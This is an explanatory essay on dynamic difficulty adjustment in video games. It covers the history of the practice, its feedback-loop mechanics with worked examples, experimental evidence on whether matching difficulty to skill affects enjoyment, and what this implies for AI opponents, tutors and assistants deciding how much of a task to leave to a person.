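# What dynamic difficulty adjustment in games teaches about AI that preserves challenge

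## What is dynamic difficulty adjustment, and what does it have to do with AI?

Dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA) is the automatic change of a game's difficulty during play, based on how the player is doing. Suppose a player of the shooting game *Half-Life* enters a fight against four enemies with her health at 45 percent. She dies repeatedly, often with most of the enemies still standing. Hunicke and Chapman used this scene in *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* to explain how their experimental system, Hamlet, should respond. It might leave a health pack in the room, strengthen her ammunition or make the enemies shoot less accurately. If she kept struggling, Hamlet could also weaken the enemies that had yet to appear, or swap them for a type she had handled better. They wanted these changes to be as seamless as possible, meaning that she should not notice them.

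If she then gets through, she has beaten an easier fight than the one that killed her. Designers disagree about whether that matters and whether the game should tell her. Adjustment is hidden if the player hasn't been told about it, and disclosed if she knows it exists, though she only sometimes knows the rule. An AI system that can do a person's task for her raises much the same questions, because someone has to decide how much difficulty to leave in place and whether to tell her.

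### Other ways of setting the difficulty

The simplest alternative is to give every buyer the same fixed difficulty. Andy Gavin, a co-founder of the studio Naughty Dog, recalls how rough the tuning could be for *Crash Bandicoot* (1996), a cartoon running and jumping game. Requests came from Europe to make the game harder because Europeans supposedly liked a challenge, so he built in a way to remove continue points, the places where a player resumes after dying, from the European version. The Japanese version got extra ones. Even if Europeans did like a challenge on average, many of them would still have had the wrong difficulty.

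Settings that the player chooses, such as easy, medium and hard, do better than that. In *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames*, Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga (2020) describe two weaknesses in them. A short list of levels may not include one that suits a given player, and the difficulty within a level may rise faster or slower than the player learns. The writer Andrew Glassner argued for banning such settings. Game Developer's *The Designer's Notebook* (2008) summarizes a reply by the game designer Ernest Adams, who prefers to keep them. He objects that DDA would flatten a game's pacing. If every challenge felt equally hard, he argued, playing would be like hearing a Beethoven symphony with every note at the same volume. That is a good objection to holding difficulty constant, but a designer can also adjust toward a target that rises and falls. The zombie shooter *Left 4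 Dead* (2008) has an automatic "AI Director" that does roughly this, sending in enemies and easing off according to how the players are coping. Adams also worries that players feel patronized when they find out about the adjustment, and that problem is harder to solve through design.

A handicap makes a contest closer by giving the weaker side an advantage or the stronger side a burden. Golfers and chess players use handicaps, and normally both sides agree to the handicap and know its size before they start. O'Reilly's *Chapter 6. Resistance*, from a textbook on game design, mentions handicaps along with another way to go easy on a novice, which is for the skilled player to play below her level. Because the novice may never find out, this is closer to hidden adjustment than to a handicap, although the final score may be the same.

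Matchmaking software, which chooses a player's opponents and teammates in an online game, can make the game much harder or easier without changing the rules, the weapons or the computer-controlled enemies. Players used to choose their own opponents. *topical media & game development* lists picking opponents of equal skill, along with handicaps and chosen levels, as ways in which players control the challenge they face. DDA moves that control from the player to a program, which uses it during play.

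### Early games and an early statement of the aim

Automatic difficulty adjustment is about as old as the commercial video game. In Midway's arcade game *Gun Fight* (1975), two people fought a pistol duel on one screen. When one player shot the other, the machine added an obstacle, such as a cactus, to the victim's half of the screen, giving that player more cover. The program reacted to a single hit without estimating anyone's skill, and both players could see what it had done.

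In *The Art of Computer Game Design*, the designer Chris Crawford (1982) gave the practice an aim: a player's score should rise smoothly with time spent playing. To achieve this, he wrote, a designer has to create a series of related games, each interesting to players at a different level of skill. Ideally the progression would be automatic, with the advanced features arriving "as the computer recognizes proficient play", but he conceded that players more commonly had to declare their own level. Crawford also thought that a game needed an "illusion of winnability", meaning that it should look winnable to both beginners and experts but never actually be winnable.

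In Crawford's ideal, the game only gets harder, and it does so as the player improves, so reaching the advanced features is a sign that she has improved. Most of the later systems also make the game easier when she struggles, which weakens that sign. If the enemies get weaker each time she fails, she can finish the game without having learned much.

*Zanac* (1986), a Japanese shooting game by Compile, had an "Automatic Level of Difficulty Control" that made the game harder when the player fired often or collected better weapons, and easier when she lost a life. The instruction manual disclosed this system, so a player who had read the manual could exploit it, for instance by shooting down reconnaissance planes to lower the difficulty.

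*Crash Bandicoot*, by contrast, did not tell players that it was adjusting the difficulty. Naughty Dog's *Making Crash Bandicoot by Andy Gavin and Jason Rubin* (2011), on Gavin's website, includes an account by Rubin, the studio's other founder, of how the team came to this approach. They first made players earn the right to continue after dying, but found that this punished those who needed help and bored those who did not. They then began to help players who were failing. When players died repeatedly in a sequence where the hero runs from a rolling boulder, the boulder slowed down a little each time. After many deaths, an ordinary fruit crate would turn into a continue point. The team called this DDA, and its rule was to "help weaker players without changing the game for the better players". Rubin adds that players never realized they were all playing slightly different games. His recollections,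 published fifteen years after the game's release, are good evidence of what the team intended, but he offers no data on what players noticed.

Nine years after *Crash*, the horror game *Resident Evil 4* (2005) went further by also becoming harder for players who were doing well. Engadget's *'Resident Evil 4' secretly adjusted its difficulty for you* (2015) reports that enemies hit harder and behaved more aggressively against them, and that the publisher, Capcom, had never confirmed it. A video transcript on Amara identifies one official source, a strategy guide that came out almost a year after the game; the adjustment wasn't mentioned in the menu or the manual. The game also shows that DDA can work together with a difficulty setting the player chooses. On Normal, a player starts at grade 4 of a ten-point scale and can drop to 2 or rise to 7, so the setting fixes the range and the program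 adjusts the difficulty within it. The series' producer, Yoshiaki Hirabayashi, told Twinfinite that the team had tuned the adjustment to keep up the dread and tension however well the player was doing.

### Flow, immersion and engagement

Much of the case for DDA rests on flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete, enjoyable absorption in an activity. Game researchers usually draw flow as a channel on a graph, with skill along the bottom and challenge up the side. A person above the channel faces more than she can manage and becomes anxious, while a person below it is bored. Her position depends on the difficulty-skill ratio, meaning how hard the task is relative to her ability. Hunicke and Chapman designed Hamlet to keep players inside the channel. Sepulveda and colleagues give DDA the same purpose and add that the player should not notice the changes.

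Designers have perhaps trusted this picture too much. In *Rethinking dynamic difficulty adjustment for video game design*, Guo, Thawonmas and Ren reviewed the literature, reported mixed results for DDA and called its reliance on flow theory "unhealthy". Part of the trouble is that "difficulty" has two meanings. *Atari Games Challenge* (2026) separates objective difficulty, the player's probability of failing at a specific task, from subjective difficulty, her own view of how she is performing. A program can estimate the probability of failure from her play, but it can learn her own view only by asking her. So a game may match its planned failure rate exactly while she finds it far too easy.

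Immersion is how involved a player feels in a game, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. It overlaps with flow but requires less challenge, since a player can be immersed in the story of a game that is hardly difficult. Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *Adaptation in Digital Games*, describe the risk that worries skeptics of DDA, which is that players may get a tailored and perhaps "watered down" experience instead of a true sense of challenge. If so, adjustment could spoil the immersion it is supposed to protect.

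Engagement differs from both because it refers to what people do, such as how long they play or whether they play again, rather than what they say they feel. Companies have an interest in it. *Solutions for dynamic difficulty adjustment in digital games* (2025), a review of 34 studies, lists keeping players from abandoning a game as one purpose of DDA, and Sepulveda and colleagues mention DDA's possible effects on player retention and revenue. But long play is weak evidence that people are enjoying themselves, since they also keep playing because they are stuck or because they have paid.

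None of the three measures skill. To test Hamlet, Hunicke and Chapman planned to attach heart-rate monitors to players and consider the system a success if it kept them equally aroused while keeping them alive longer. Hamlet could pass that test even if players were no better at the game after hours of play.

### The choice an AI system faces

An AI system that can finish a person's task is in a similar position to the designer with the boulder. It can do all of the task, do part of it, or give a hint and wait. Its builders have to decide how much it should leave to the person and what it should say about how the work is split.

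The comparison has a large flaw, because people play games for the experience but do most work to get something done. If Naughty Dog had removed the chase for struggling players, it would have taken away part of what they had bought. Someone filing a tax return wants it to be correct and would be delighted if the difficulty vanished. An assistant that left a few sums undone to keep her in the flow channel would be a bad assistant. Lessons from games therefore apply to work only where the person has another reason to make the effort, because she enjoys it, wants to learn or needs to stay able to check the result. The stakes also matter, and keeping a task challenging may be indefensible in a hospital even if it would be welcome in a puzzle.

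A smaller difference is that a game's designer can change the task itself, for example by slowing a boulder so that it is easier to escape. An assistant helping someone with their taxes cannot simplify the tax code. It can change only how much of the work the person does, which makes it more like a helper inside the game than like the game's designer. How much this matters depends on which of three roles the AI has.

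As an *opponent*, AI is still close to the games where DDA began, except that the imbalance has reversed. In 1982 Crawford admitted that his computer opponents needed forces at least twice as large as the human's to be competitive. Programs now have to play below their full strength. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes one of them, AlphaDDA, which builds on AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at superhuman strength. AlphaDDA estimates who is winning during the game. To weaken its play, it can examine fewer possible continuations before it moves or switch off more of its neural network at random. According to *Minibal* (2026), DDA systems typically alter a game's settings and leave the opponent's decision-making alone. People may well care about the difference, because an enemy with half its health still fights as well as it can, whereas an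 agent that chooses worse moves on purpose is doing what human players call letting someone win.

A *tutor* has a different measure of success, because the pupil is supposed to need it less over time. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (2026) places DDA in the history of training software and notes that DDA systems reacted within seconds, while earlier tutoring programs stepped in only between attempts at a problem. But the builders of DDA systems optimized them for engagement, flow and satisfaction rather than for lasting competence or the transfer of skills. That history still influences serious games, which are made for purposes such as training or therapy. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Design Process of a Self Adaptive Smart Serious Games Ecosystem*, write that DDA began as a way to keep players in flow and that serious games now use it to improve outcomes "through better and longer play".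 Longer practice often helps, but it is only a means to learning. A tutor that holds a pupil's success rate steady by giving more and more help could be pleasant to use but teach very little.

The *assistant* is the role furthest from games. People bring it tasks that have a purpose of their own, so the sensible default is to do them. But some users want to keep part of the effort, and some tools include productive friction, which is effort or delay added deliberately to keep the user thinking. These users can be hard to tell from the others. A programmer who asks for help with a bug may want it fixed quickly, or may be learning the language and prefer a hint, and she could type the same sentence in either case. A game that misjudges a player does little harm, since she loses some fun and may never know. If an assistant misjudges the programmer and quietly holds back, she loses working time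 or ships a worse program, and has no way of knowing that better help was available. The assistant can ask which she wants in one question, which is the equivalent of a difficulty menu.

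## How does a game measure a player and change the difficulty?

A game that adjusts its own difficulty repeatedly measures how the player is doing, compares the result with a target, and changes a setting if the two differ. Most commercial systems work roughly this way, according to *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment* (Cutting, Deterding and colleagues, 2023). A racing game may track the player's position, and another game may track how often she fails a level. When the measurement moves away from the target the developers chose, the program changes the strength or number of her opponents. Companies usually keep the target secret, so researchers who run experiments on a commercial game often can't tell what target the game used.

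Developers have to decide what to measure. Sepulveda and colleagues give the example of *Pac-Man*, where researchers counted how often the player hit a wall, pressed a key or changed direction. Lives lost and pills eaten over time are more direct signs of failure and success. Sepulveda and colleagues think three to five such measurements are enough for most games. Choosing target values for them is harder. They consider the developer's guess the worst source, even after years of experience. They prefer results from a computer player of medium ability, and most of all results from test players who reported having fun. Even with that last source, the finished game only compares the player's lives and pills with those of the test players, and doesn't measure whether the player is having fun.

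### A worked example

Take a game with a long series of similar fights. After every ten fights, the program works out w, the share that the player won, and updates the enemies' health h:

new h = h × (1 + 0.5(w − 0.6))

The target is for her to win 60 percent of her fights, and the 0.5 sets how strongly the program reacts when her win rate differs from that. Suppose h starts at 100. If she wins nine of the ten fights, w is 0.9, the multiplier is 1.15 and h rises to 115. If she wins three, the multiplier is 0.85 and h falls to 85. If she wins six, h stays at 100.

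Now suppose she gets better. To see what happens, we need some assumption about how skill and enemy health combine, and a simple one is that her chance of winning is s/(s + h), where s is her skill. With s at 150 and h at 100 she wins 60 percent of her fights, so the game leaves her alone. Then she practises until s is 300. Ignoring luck, her results develop like this:

| Adjustments since she improved | Enemy health | Share of fights won |
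|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75% |
| 5 | 135 | 69% |
| 10 | 161 | 65% |
| 20 | 188 | 61% |
| In the long run | 200 | 60% |

The player still wins exactly as often as she did before she became twice as good. The formula for her chance of winning affects how quickly she returns to that win rate, but not the rate itself. Enemy health stops changing only when the multiplier is 1, which requires w to be 0.6, so every player whom the game can keep up with ends up winning 60 percent of the time. Her improvement has raised h instead of her win rate, and a game with hidden adjustment doesn't show her h.

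A designer can let the player benefit from some of her progress by capping h. If h can't rise above 150, she ends up winning 67 percent of her fights instead of 60. Sepulveda and colleagues also recommend upper and lower limits, but to keep players from noticing the changes. They also advise smaller and less frequent adjustments after the opening of the game, to leave room for the player's skills to grow. In the example, replacing 0.5 with a smaller number would give her a longer run of good results before the enemies caught up.

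### Threshold rules and Hamlet

The simplest systems change the difficulty only when a measurement crosses a threshold. The boulder in *Crash Bandicoot* worked roughly this way, slowing down only for players who had died. A more general version from Sepulveda and colleagues divides the player's performance by the performance the developers expect at that point in the game, and leaves the difficulty alone if the result is between 0.8 and 1.2. A *Pac-Man* player who should have eaten 50 pills by now but has eaten 35 scores 0.7, so the game becomes easier.

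Hamlet, the system that Hunicke and Chapman built for *Half-Life*, keeps statistics on the damage the player takes, estimates how much more she is likely to take, and calculates the probability that her health will run out. If that probability exceeds a threshold, Hamlet intervenes. Hunicke and Chapman borrowed the method from inventory theory, which businesses use to avoid running out of stock. In the game, the stock is the player's health and ammunition, which enemies use up and packs in the level replenish.

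Such a forecast is sensitive to the player's health. Suppose she has 45 points of health, and the damage from the coming fight follows a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. She then has about a 31 percent chance of dying. A health pack worth 15 points lowers that to about 2 percent. The designer still has to decide which risk is right. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment (DDA) as Inspiration for Game Audio* (2025), a set of teaching slides, distinguishes a comfort zone, where the player is challenged but fairly safe, from a discomfort zone, where supplies are short and she is often close to death.

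Forecasting lets the game help a player before she fails, whereas a simpler rule would help only after she had died repeatedly. But if the forecast is wrong, a player who would have survived with two points of health gets a health pack she didn't need and loses what might have been her best moment in the game.

### Rubber-banding

In many racing games, computer-controlled cars speed up when they fall behind the player and slow down when they get ahead. Designers call this rubber-banding. Suppose a car goes 1 percent faster for every 50 metres it is behind. A player who drives 2 percent faster than the car's normal speed pulls away until she leads by 100 metres. The car then matches her speed, and the gap stays the same for the rest of the race. Without rubber-banding, she would lead by 100 metres after 5 kilometres and by a kilometre after 50.

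A player who is 4 percent faster would lead by 200 metres, so skill still shows in the result, though much less than it should. In the fights above, skill didn't show at all, because the enemies' extra health carries over from one fight to the next, whereas the rival's extra speed depends on the current gap and vanishes when the gap does.

Rubber-banding also makes the end of a race count for more than the start. If no rival is ever more than 100 metres behind, the player can lose the race by crashing on the last lap, however well she drove on the earlier ones. Rubber-banding is also hard to hide, because she can see the other cars catching up. The teaching slides use *Mario Kart 8* as an example of rubber-banding that players notice.

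### Ratings

To choose suitable opponents, matchmaking software needs an estimate of every player's strength. Chess uses the Elo system, which gives each player a number. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. If A is rated 200 points above B, the exponent is −0.5, 10 to that power is about 0.32, and A's expected score is 1/1.32, or about 0.76. Over a hundred games, A should score about 76 points and B about 24. A could reach 76 with 76 wins and 24 losses, or with 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses, since the formula predicts only the total.

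After each game, the system changes a player's rating by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant. With K at 20, A, the favorite, gains 4.8 points for beating B and loses 15.2 for losing. This is also a feedback loop, but it corrects the estimate of the player instead of the difficulty of the game. Matchmaking software can then use the estimate to set the difficulty. For example, it can give a player an expected score of 0.6 by choosing an opponent rated about 70 points lower. It can also be designed for other aims, such as keeping people playing for as long as possible.

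Unlike the enemy-health rule, ratings preserve a record of a player's improvement. If the software always finds her an equal opponent, she will score about 50 percent however much she improves. But she can watch her rating climb from 1200 to 1400. By the formula, that means she could now expect to score 76 percent against her former self.

Cutting and colleagues point out that rating systems such as Elo and TrueSkill, which is used for digital games, depend on large records of past matches. A newcomer has no record, so the choice of their first few opponents is largely guesswork.

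### Aiming for a score instead of a win

For their own experiment, Cutting and colleagues wanted an opponent that could give a close game to a player it knew nothing about. They wrote a small board game, *Explorers vs Owls*, in which two sides move pieces around a grid of hexagonal tiles. Each tile holds one to three coins, which a side collects by landing on it. When a piece leaves a tile, the tile turns to lava, so the board shrinks as the game goes on. The side with more coins at the end wins.

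The computer plays the owls using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that also helped AlphaGo beat top human players at Go. To choose a move, the computer builds a tree of possible moves and replies. It follows a promising branch to its end, adds a new move there, and plays random moves until the game is over. Then it scores the final position and passes the score back up the branch, so that moves leading to good endings rate higher the next time. In *Explorers vs Owls* the computer goes through these steps 7,500 times before each move.

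Normally, such a program scores a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Cutting and colleagues changed only this scoring, so that an ending scores higher the closer its margin (the human's coins minus the computer's) is to a chosen target. The balanced version aimed for a margin of 0, the easy one for a human win by 15 and the hard one for a human loss by 15. Fifteen coins is about half of what a typical player collected in their pilot tests. They also shifted the targets by three coins, the most that one move can earn, to allow for the human's advantage of moving first.

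Suppose one move would probably leave the computer 12 coins ahead at the end and another would leave it 1 behind. An ordinary program picks the first, while the balanced version picks the second. If the human then blunders, the balanced version looks for moves that will let her catch up. It doesn't need an estimate of her skill, because it plans afresh from the current position on every turn. But it must play well, since a weak program couldn't reliably win by 15 or bring a game to a draw. Simulating more games makes it more accurate, and Cutting and colleagues turned away participants whose computers were too slow.

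In an experiment, the method reached its target margins without participants noticing, and the study found no significant effect of the margin on enjoyment or engagement. The method also hides a player's progress more thoroughly than any other system here. With a target of 0, a player who improves will still nearly draw game after game, at least until she becomes too strong for the program to keep the score close. Even when the score is close, the computer's moves may not resemble those of a person of equal strength, which human-like chess programs try to produce.

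### Rewriting the level

Most systems change numbers, such as enemy health or speed, but not the level's layout, so a player who can't manage a certain jump still has to make it. *Adaptive level modification via player skill classification and large language models* (Elshamy, Aliedin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for *Super Mario Bros.* that rewrites the terrain. The system divides each level into six pieces. A classifier labels the player as beginner, normal or expert based on twelve measurements of play, including her speed, how near she is to a gap and how often she switches between actions.

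The label determines a short instruction. For an expert, it might be to add more enemies, and for a beginner, to fill in the gaps. A language model, Devstral Medium, expands the instruction into detailed edits and then makes them on a text version of the piece. A program then searches for a route through the edited piece using walking, falling and jumps of up to four tiles. If it finds no route, the game keeps the original piece.

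Elshamy and colleagues tested the parts separately. To get examples of different skill levels, they trained expert computer players for 300,000 steps and beginners for only 20,000, and they added recordings of people deliberately imitating each level. The classifier labelled 97.8 percent of the test samples correctly, but this doesn't establish that it can recognize a real beginner. A program had labelled the human recordings by grouping them on much the same measurements that the classifier later received, with the fastest group counting as experts, so high agreement was to be expected.

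Elshamy and colleagues tested the rewriting without players. They applied six instructions to each of fifteen levels and got 85 changed levels, of which the checking program could complete 63, or 74 percent. But the program could complete only 12 of the 15 original levels, which people have been finishing since 1985, so it must reject some levels that can be completed. Changed versions of the other three could account for up to 18 of the 22 failures. The pieces for beginners were flatter and safer than the rest. Normal and expert pieces differed in how uneven the ground was, but not significantly in the density of obstacles or the balance between rewards and hazards. Elshamy and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether players would find the changed levels easier, harder or more enjoyable.

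A change in terrain is also harder to hide than a change in enemy health, because a player who returns to a level may remember a gap that is no longer there. *An Experimental Testbed to Enable Auto-Dynamic Difficulty in Modern Video Games* warns that abrupt changes can break immersion. Sepulveda and colleagues suggest making conspicuous changes during loading screens or in places the player hasn't yet seen.

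### When to leave the difficulty alone

A feedback loop that adjusts difficulty too readily can make a game worse than a fixed difficulty would. For example, a game might have only two enemy settings, with a player winning 80 percent of her fights on the easier one and 40 percent on the harder one. A program that targets a 60 percent win rate will keep switching between them, because one is too easy and the other too hard. Control engineers call this oscillation, and smaller steps in difficulty would fix it here.

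Difficulty can also oscillate if the program counts the same results more than once. In the worked example, the program waits for ten new fights before each change. If it instead updated h after every fight, still using the last ten results, enemy health would rise from 100 to 201 for a player who kept w at 0.9 for five fights. She would then start losing, but her old wins would stay in the record for a while and keep raising h.

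Even when the program waits, luck can trigger unnecessary changes. A player whose true chance of winning each fight is 60 percent will win nine or ten fights out of ten about 5 percent of the time, and three or fewer about 5 percent of the time. So in roughly one block out of ten, the game changes enemy health by 15 percent or more although her skill hasn't changed. If the program ignored any result from five to seven wins, it would leave enemy health unchanged about two thirds of the time for this player, but it would take longer to detect a player who really was struggling.

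Melo Legarda and colleagues, a Colombian team, built a system around a rule for holding back and published it in *Applied Sciences* in August 2026. Fukai (2026) describes it in detail in *Melo Legarda ら*, a Japanese digest of the paper. The player wears a chest-strap heart-rate sensor while playing *Sorting Quest*, a game that teaches methods of sorting a list. Before the game starts, she reads quietly for 90 seconds and then plays a hectic minigame for another 90, which gives the program her own low and high heart rates. The target heart rate is a narrow band around the midpoint between them.

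Every two seconds the program classifies her heart rate as low, on target or high. Slower checks, every 12 and every 30 seconds, use the variation in the time between heartbeats. The program accepts a new state only if it has appeared in at least two of the last three readings, except when a slower check strongly contradicts the heart rate. If one reading in ten were wrong and the errors were independent, at least two of three readings would be wrong less than 3 percent of the time. Real errors are probably not independent, since a strap that has slipped will still be out of place two seconds later. After accepting a state, the program can change the game's speed, the time limit, the tempo of the music and the basic difficulty of the task.

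Melo Legarda and colleagues recorded eight sessions totaling 6 hours and 48 minutes. The program accepted 191 changes of state and held back 83, about three in ten. The game changed an average of 2.06 seconds after a sensor reading. They also ran the classification on 50 stretches of public heartbeat data with rough activity labels, and it matched 34 of them. These results measure how quick and stable the program is. The team collected no reports of players' experience and, as Fukai stresses, did not claim that the adjustments made the game more fun. The results also don't show whether the rule was right to hold back the 83 changes, because the team didn't know how the players felt at those moments.

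### Misreading the player

In *User Experience With Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Methods for an Affective Exergame*, a study of an exercise game, Melo Legarda and colleagues call performance the simplest and most popular basis for dynamic difficulty adjustment, but note that a frustrated player can still get a high score. They turned to heart rate because scores don't show how hard a game feels to the player. But the heart beats faster both when a player is overwhelmed and when she is thrilled, and a game that slows down because she is thrilled spoils her fun.

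Measuring players' physiology is still rare outside research. Cutting and colleagues knew of no commercial DDA system that used anything except players' behaviour or results. *Nevermind* (2015), a horror game Fukai mentions, is close to an exception because it distorts its world more as a heart-rate sensor detects signs of fear in the player.

A program may also measure a failure correctly but mistake its cause. If a player dies to a weak enemy, the enemy may be too strong for her, or an earlier fight may have left her with little health. Sepulveda and colleagues recommend looking at how she lost her health. A sudden drop is a reason to weaken the attacker, or to remove some of the attackers if a group caused it. If there was no sudden drop, the waves of enemies may be arriving too fast.

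*CFI*, a paper on virtual-reality games for people recovering the use of an arm, applies the same idea where mistakes do more harm. When a patient's hit rate falls, the program checks where the missed targets were. Misses at the far end of the patient's reach suggest that the movements are too wide, so the program reduces the range. If most of the misses were within reach, the problem is more likely muscle strength. A rule based only on the hit rate could make the wrong part of the task easier, and the patient would keep missing while getting less of the exercise she could do.

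Speed, which Elshamy and colleagues used to name their skill groups, is also easy to misread. An expert who is looking for hidden coins may move through a level as slowly as a beginner who is afraid of the next gap. The system might then fill in the gap and remove the enemies, even though the expert doesn't want an easier level.

### Losing on purpose

Some players may deliberately play worse than they can. The loop makes the game easier when a player fails, so anyone who knows or guesses the rule can fail on purpose, much as readers of the *Zanac* manual could make that game easier by shooting down the right planes.

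In the worked example, a player who deliberately loses ten fights in a row brings the multiplier down to 0.7, and after thirty losses enemy health has dropped from 100 to 34. She can then try her hardest for about sixty fights before it returns to 100, because even a perfect record raises it by only 20 percent every ten fights. If losing carries no penalty and those sixty fights include the ones with rewards, this is a sensible plan. Players can manipulate ratings the same way. With K at 20, twenty deliberate losses to equally rated opponents lower a player's rating by 200 points, and she can then expect to score 0.76 against the opponents the software finds for her. This hurts the weaker players she is matched with.

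More sophisticated measurement doesn't necessarily catch players who lose on purpose to make the game easier. The people who recorded beginner play for Elshamy and colleagues were imitating beginners, so a classifier trained on their recordings may well mistake a player who is pretending for a real beginner. Limiting the adjustment works better. If enemy health can't fall below 80, losing on purpose can't lower it any further. But the same floor applies to a player who really can't win at 80, and the program can't distinguish the two from ten lost fights.

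## Do people enjoy a task more when its difficulty matches their skill?

A program that adjusts difficulty needs a target, and most designers take theirs from flow theory. According to the theory, enjoyment rises as a task gets harder, peaks when the difficulty matches the person's skill, and falls once the task is too hard. Psychologists call this the inverted-U hypothesis, after the shape of the curve when enjoyment is plotted against the ratio of difficulty to skill. Designers of jobs, school lessons and sports training also rely on it.

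Experiments have produced mixed results. Some have found that enjoyment peaks at intermediate difficulty, others have found that people play longest when a task is easy, and one of the most careful found no clear effect of difficulty.

### What counts as balance

To test the prediction, researchers have to decide which difficulty counts as balanced. Cutting and colleagues point out that flow theory doesn't settle this. Csikszentmihalyi and Nakamura wrote that people enjoy experiences they believe to be near "a 50/50 balance", but didn't specify what is balanced. They could mean that both sides have the same score, that the player wins half her games, or that she feels equal to the task. These conditions don't always occur together. For example, a club player who is level on pieces with a grandmaster has an equal score but almost no chance of winning.

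Researchers have put their own numbers on the right level of difficulty. Lomas, Patel and colleagues (2013), in *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments*, mention that Atkinson expected motivation to peak at a 50 percent chance of success, and Shapira at between 25 and 40 percent. In an experiment in *Pressure sensing technology for remote control*, success on 60 to 80 percent of attempts counted as roughly balanced. If anything from 25 to 80 percent can count as balance, a peak in enjoyment almost anywhere will seem to confirm the theory.

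Most studies avoid the problem by asking participants whether the task felt balanced. All 28 studies in a meta-analysis that Cutting and colleagues cite relied on such self-reports. But someone who calls a task "too hard" is already partly saying that she didn't enjoy it. Some studies even took their measure of balance from the same flow questionnaire that supplied the outcome. Although this overlap should inflate the results, the meta-analysis found only a small relation between balance and wanting to do a task for its own sake, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24, which accounts for roughly 6 percent of the variation.

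Flow theory also has more than one version. Cowley, Palomäki and colleagues (2019), in *Flow Experiences During Visuomotor Skill Acquisition Reflect Deviation From a Power-Law Learning Curve*, describe an original version in which a beginner at an easy task can be in flow, just like an expert at a hard one. In a later version, skill and challenge must both exceed some threshold, and it is unclear how to determine that threshold.

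### An opponent that aims for a draw

Cutting and colleagues controlled the score directly instead of relying on the questionnaires. They published their hypotheses before the experiment, which prevented them from choosing a convenient prediction afterwards. They recruited players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 368 players who finished, they excluded 57, mostly because the players' computers took too long over a move, leaving 311.

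Each person played a small practice game of *Explorers vs Owls* and then two full games against the easy, balanced or hard version of the computer opponent. They then rated how much control they had felt and answered seven questions about enjoyment. Finally, they learned that they had earned their payment and could either stop or play again, and this choice was the measure of engagement.

| | Easy | Balanced | Hard |
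|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 100 | 109 | 102 |
| Target margin, in coins | +15 | 0 | −15 |
| Median margin achieved | +18 | −1 | −15 |
| Won | 100% | 12.8% | 5.9% |
| Drew | 0% | 23.9% | 0% |
| Lost | 0% | 63.3% | 94.1% |
| Average enjoyment score | 39.3 | 38.2 | 37.5 |
| Chose to play again | 20% | 29% | 30% |

The groups' games went very differently, but neither enjoyment nor the choice to play again differed significantly between them. People who typically lost by 15 coins liked the game almost as much as people who won easily.

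The study may have been too small to detect a real difference in how many people chose to play again. The share who did was 10 percentage points higher in the hard group than in the easy group, but with about a hundred people in each, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points in the easy group's favor to 22 points in the hard group's. The enjoyment result is stronger evidence against the inverted U. The balanced group's average enjoyment fell between the other two, as it would if enjoyment changed in a straight line with difficulty. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that any hump in the middle is at most about two points high on the enjoyment scale, or a quarter of a standard deviation.

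Cutting and colleagues also found a small correlation between winning and playing again, which they took as a hint that easier games are more engaging. Their own figures make this hard to accept, because everyone in the easy group won and that group was the least willing to continue. Only 20 people won in the other two groups, and most of them would have had to play again for winners overall to be more willing to continue than everyone else. It seems more likely that the correlation ran the other way and losing made people slightly more willing to play again.

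Whether the balanced group's games matched its players' skill also depends on how balance is defined. The average margin was almost exactly zero, but the games were hard to win. Only 13 percent of players won, or about 25 percent if a draw counts as half a win. Cutting and colleagues accept that the best ratio, if there is one, may be one they didn't test. A ratio that produces a narrow win is an obvious candidate.

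They list other limits. The session took about seven minutes on average, so the novelty of the game could have hidden the effect of difficulty. The players were paid and may have treated the games as work, although about a quarter of them carried on without pay. Most of them were presumably new to the game, so the experiment didn't test the version of flow theory that requires high skill. The opponent adapted in all three groups, so the experiment can't show whether adaptation is better than none. It also gave the players no improvement to see, since the median change from the first full game to the second was one coin or less. If people enjoy getting better at things, the experiment removed that pleasure from every group.

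Deterding and Cutting (2023), in *Objective difficulty-skill balance impacts perceived balance but not behaviour*, answered some of this with a longer experiment. Their 309 players each had five matches of a similar game against a program that played to win, to draw or to lose. The players perceived the drawn matches as the most balanced, so the score was related to how balanced a match felt. But balance again made no difference to how they behaved, and their reports of the experience did not consistently show the predicted inverted U. Deterding and Cutting concluded that flow theory and self-determination theory, which explains motivation partly by the need to feel competent, are both too loosely specified for a severe test.

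### Evidence that matching helps

The best-known result in favor of hidden adjustment comes from Denisova and Cairns, who had 42 people play a shooting game called *Nightmares*. Players aimed to score 300 points before a visible 90-second timer ran out. The timer was accurate for 20 participants. For the other 22, the program compared their score with those of earlier test players at four points in the game, then ran the timer 1.4 times faster if they were ahead or slowed it by the same factor if they were behind. A "90-second" game could therefore last from 72 to 108 seconds. Denisova and Cairns chose to adjust the timer because people are poor at judging how much time has passed, and none of the participants reported noticing.

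The group with the adjusted timer scored 121.1 on an immersion questionnaire, and the other group scored 113.5. The difference is large, about 0.8 of a standard deviation, but with so few people the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 13 points.

It is less clear that better-matched difficulty caused the greater immersion. The two groups did not differ significantly in how challenging they found the game. The adjusted timer did prevent very low scores, which ranged from −106 to 474 with the accurate timer and from 258 to 494 with the adjusted one. Players with higher scores also tended to be more immersed, so the benefit may have come mostly from sparing weak players a humiliating result. Players whose time was cut were as immersed as those who got extra, which counts against this explanation. But Denisova and Cairns did not compare the strong players with equally strong ones on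 the accurate timer, so their study doesn't show whether the added pressure helped.

Their result doesn't contradict the one from *Explorers vs Owls*, because Denisova and Cairns compared adjustment with no adjustment, whereas Cutting and colleagues compared three targets for a program that was always adjusting. Perhaps adapting a game to the player helps, but the margin it aims for matters little. An experiment with several targets and an unadjusted group could test this.

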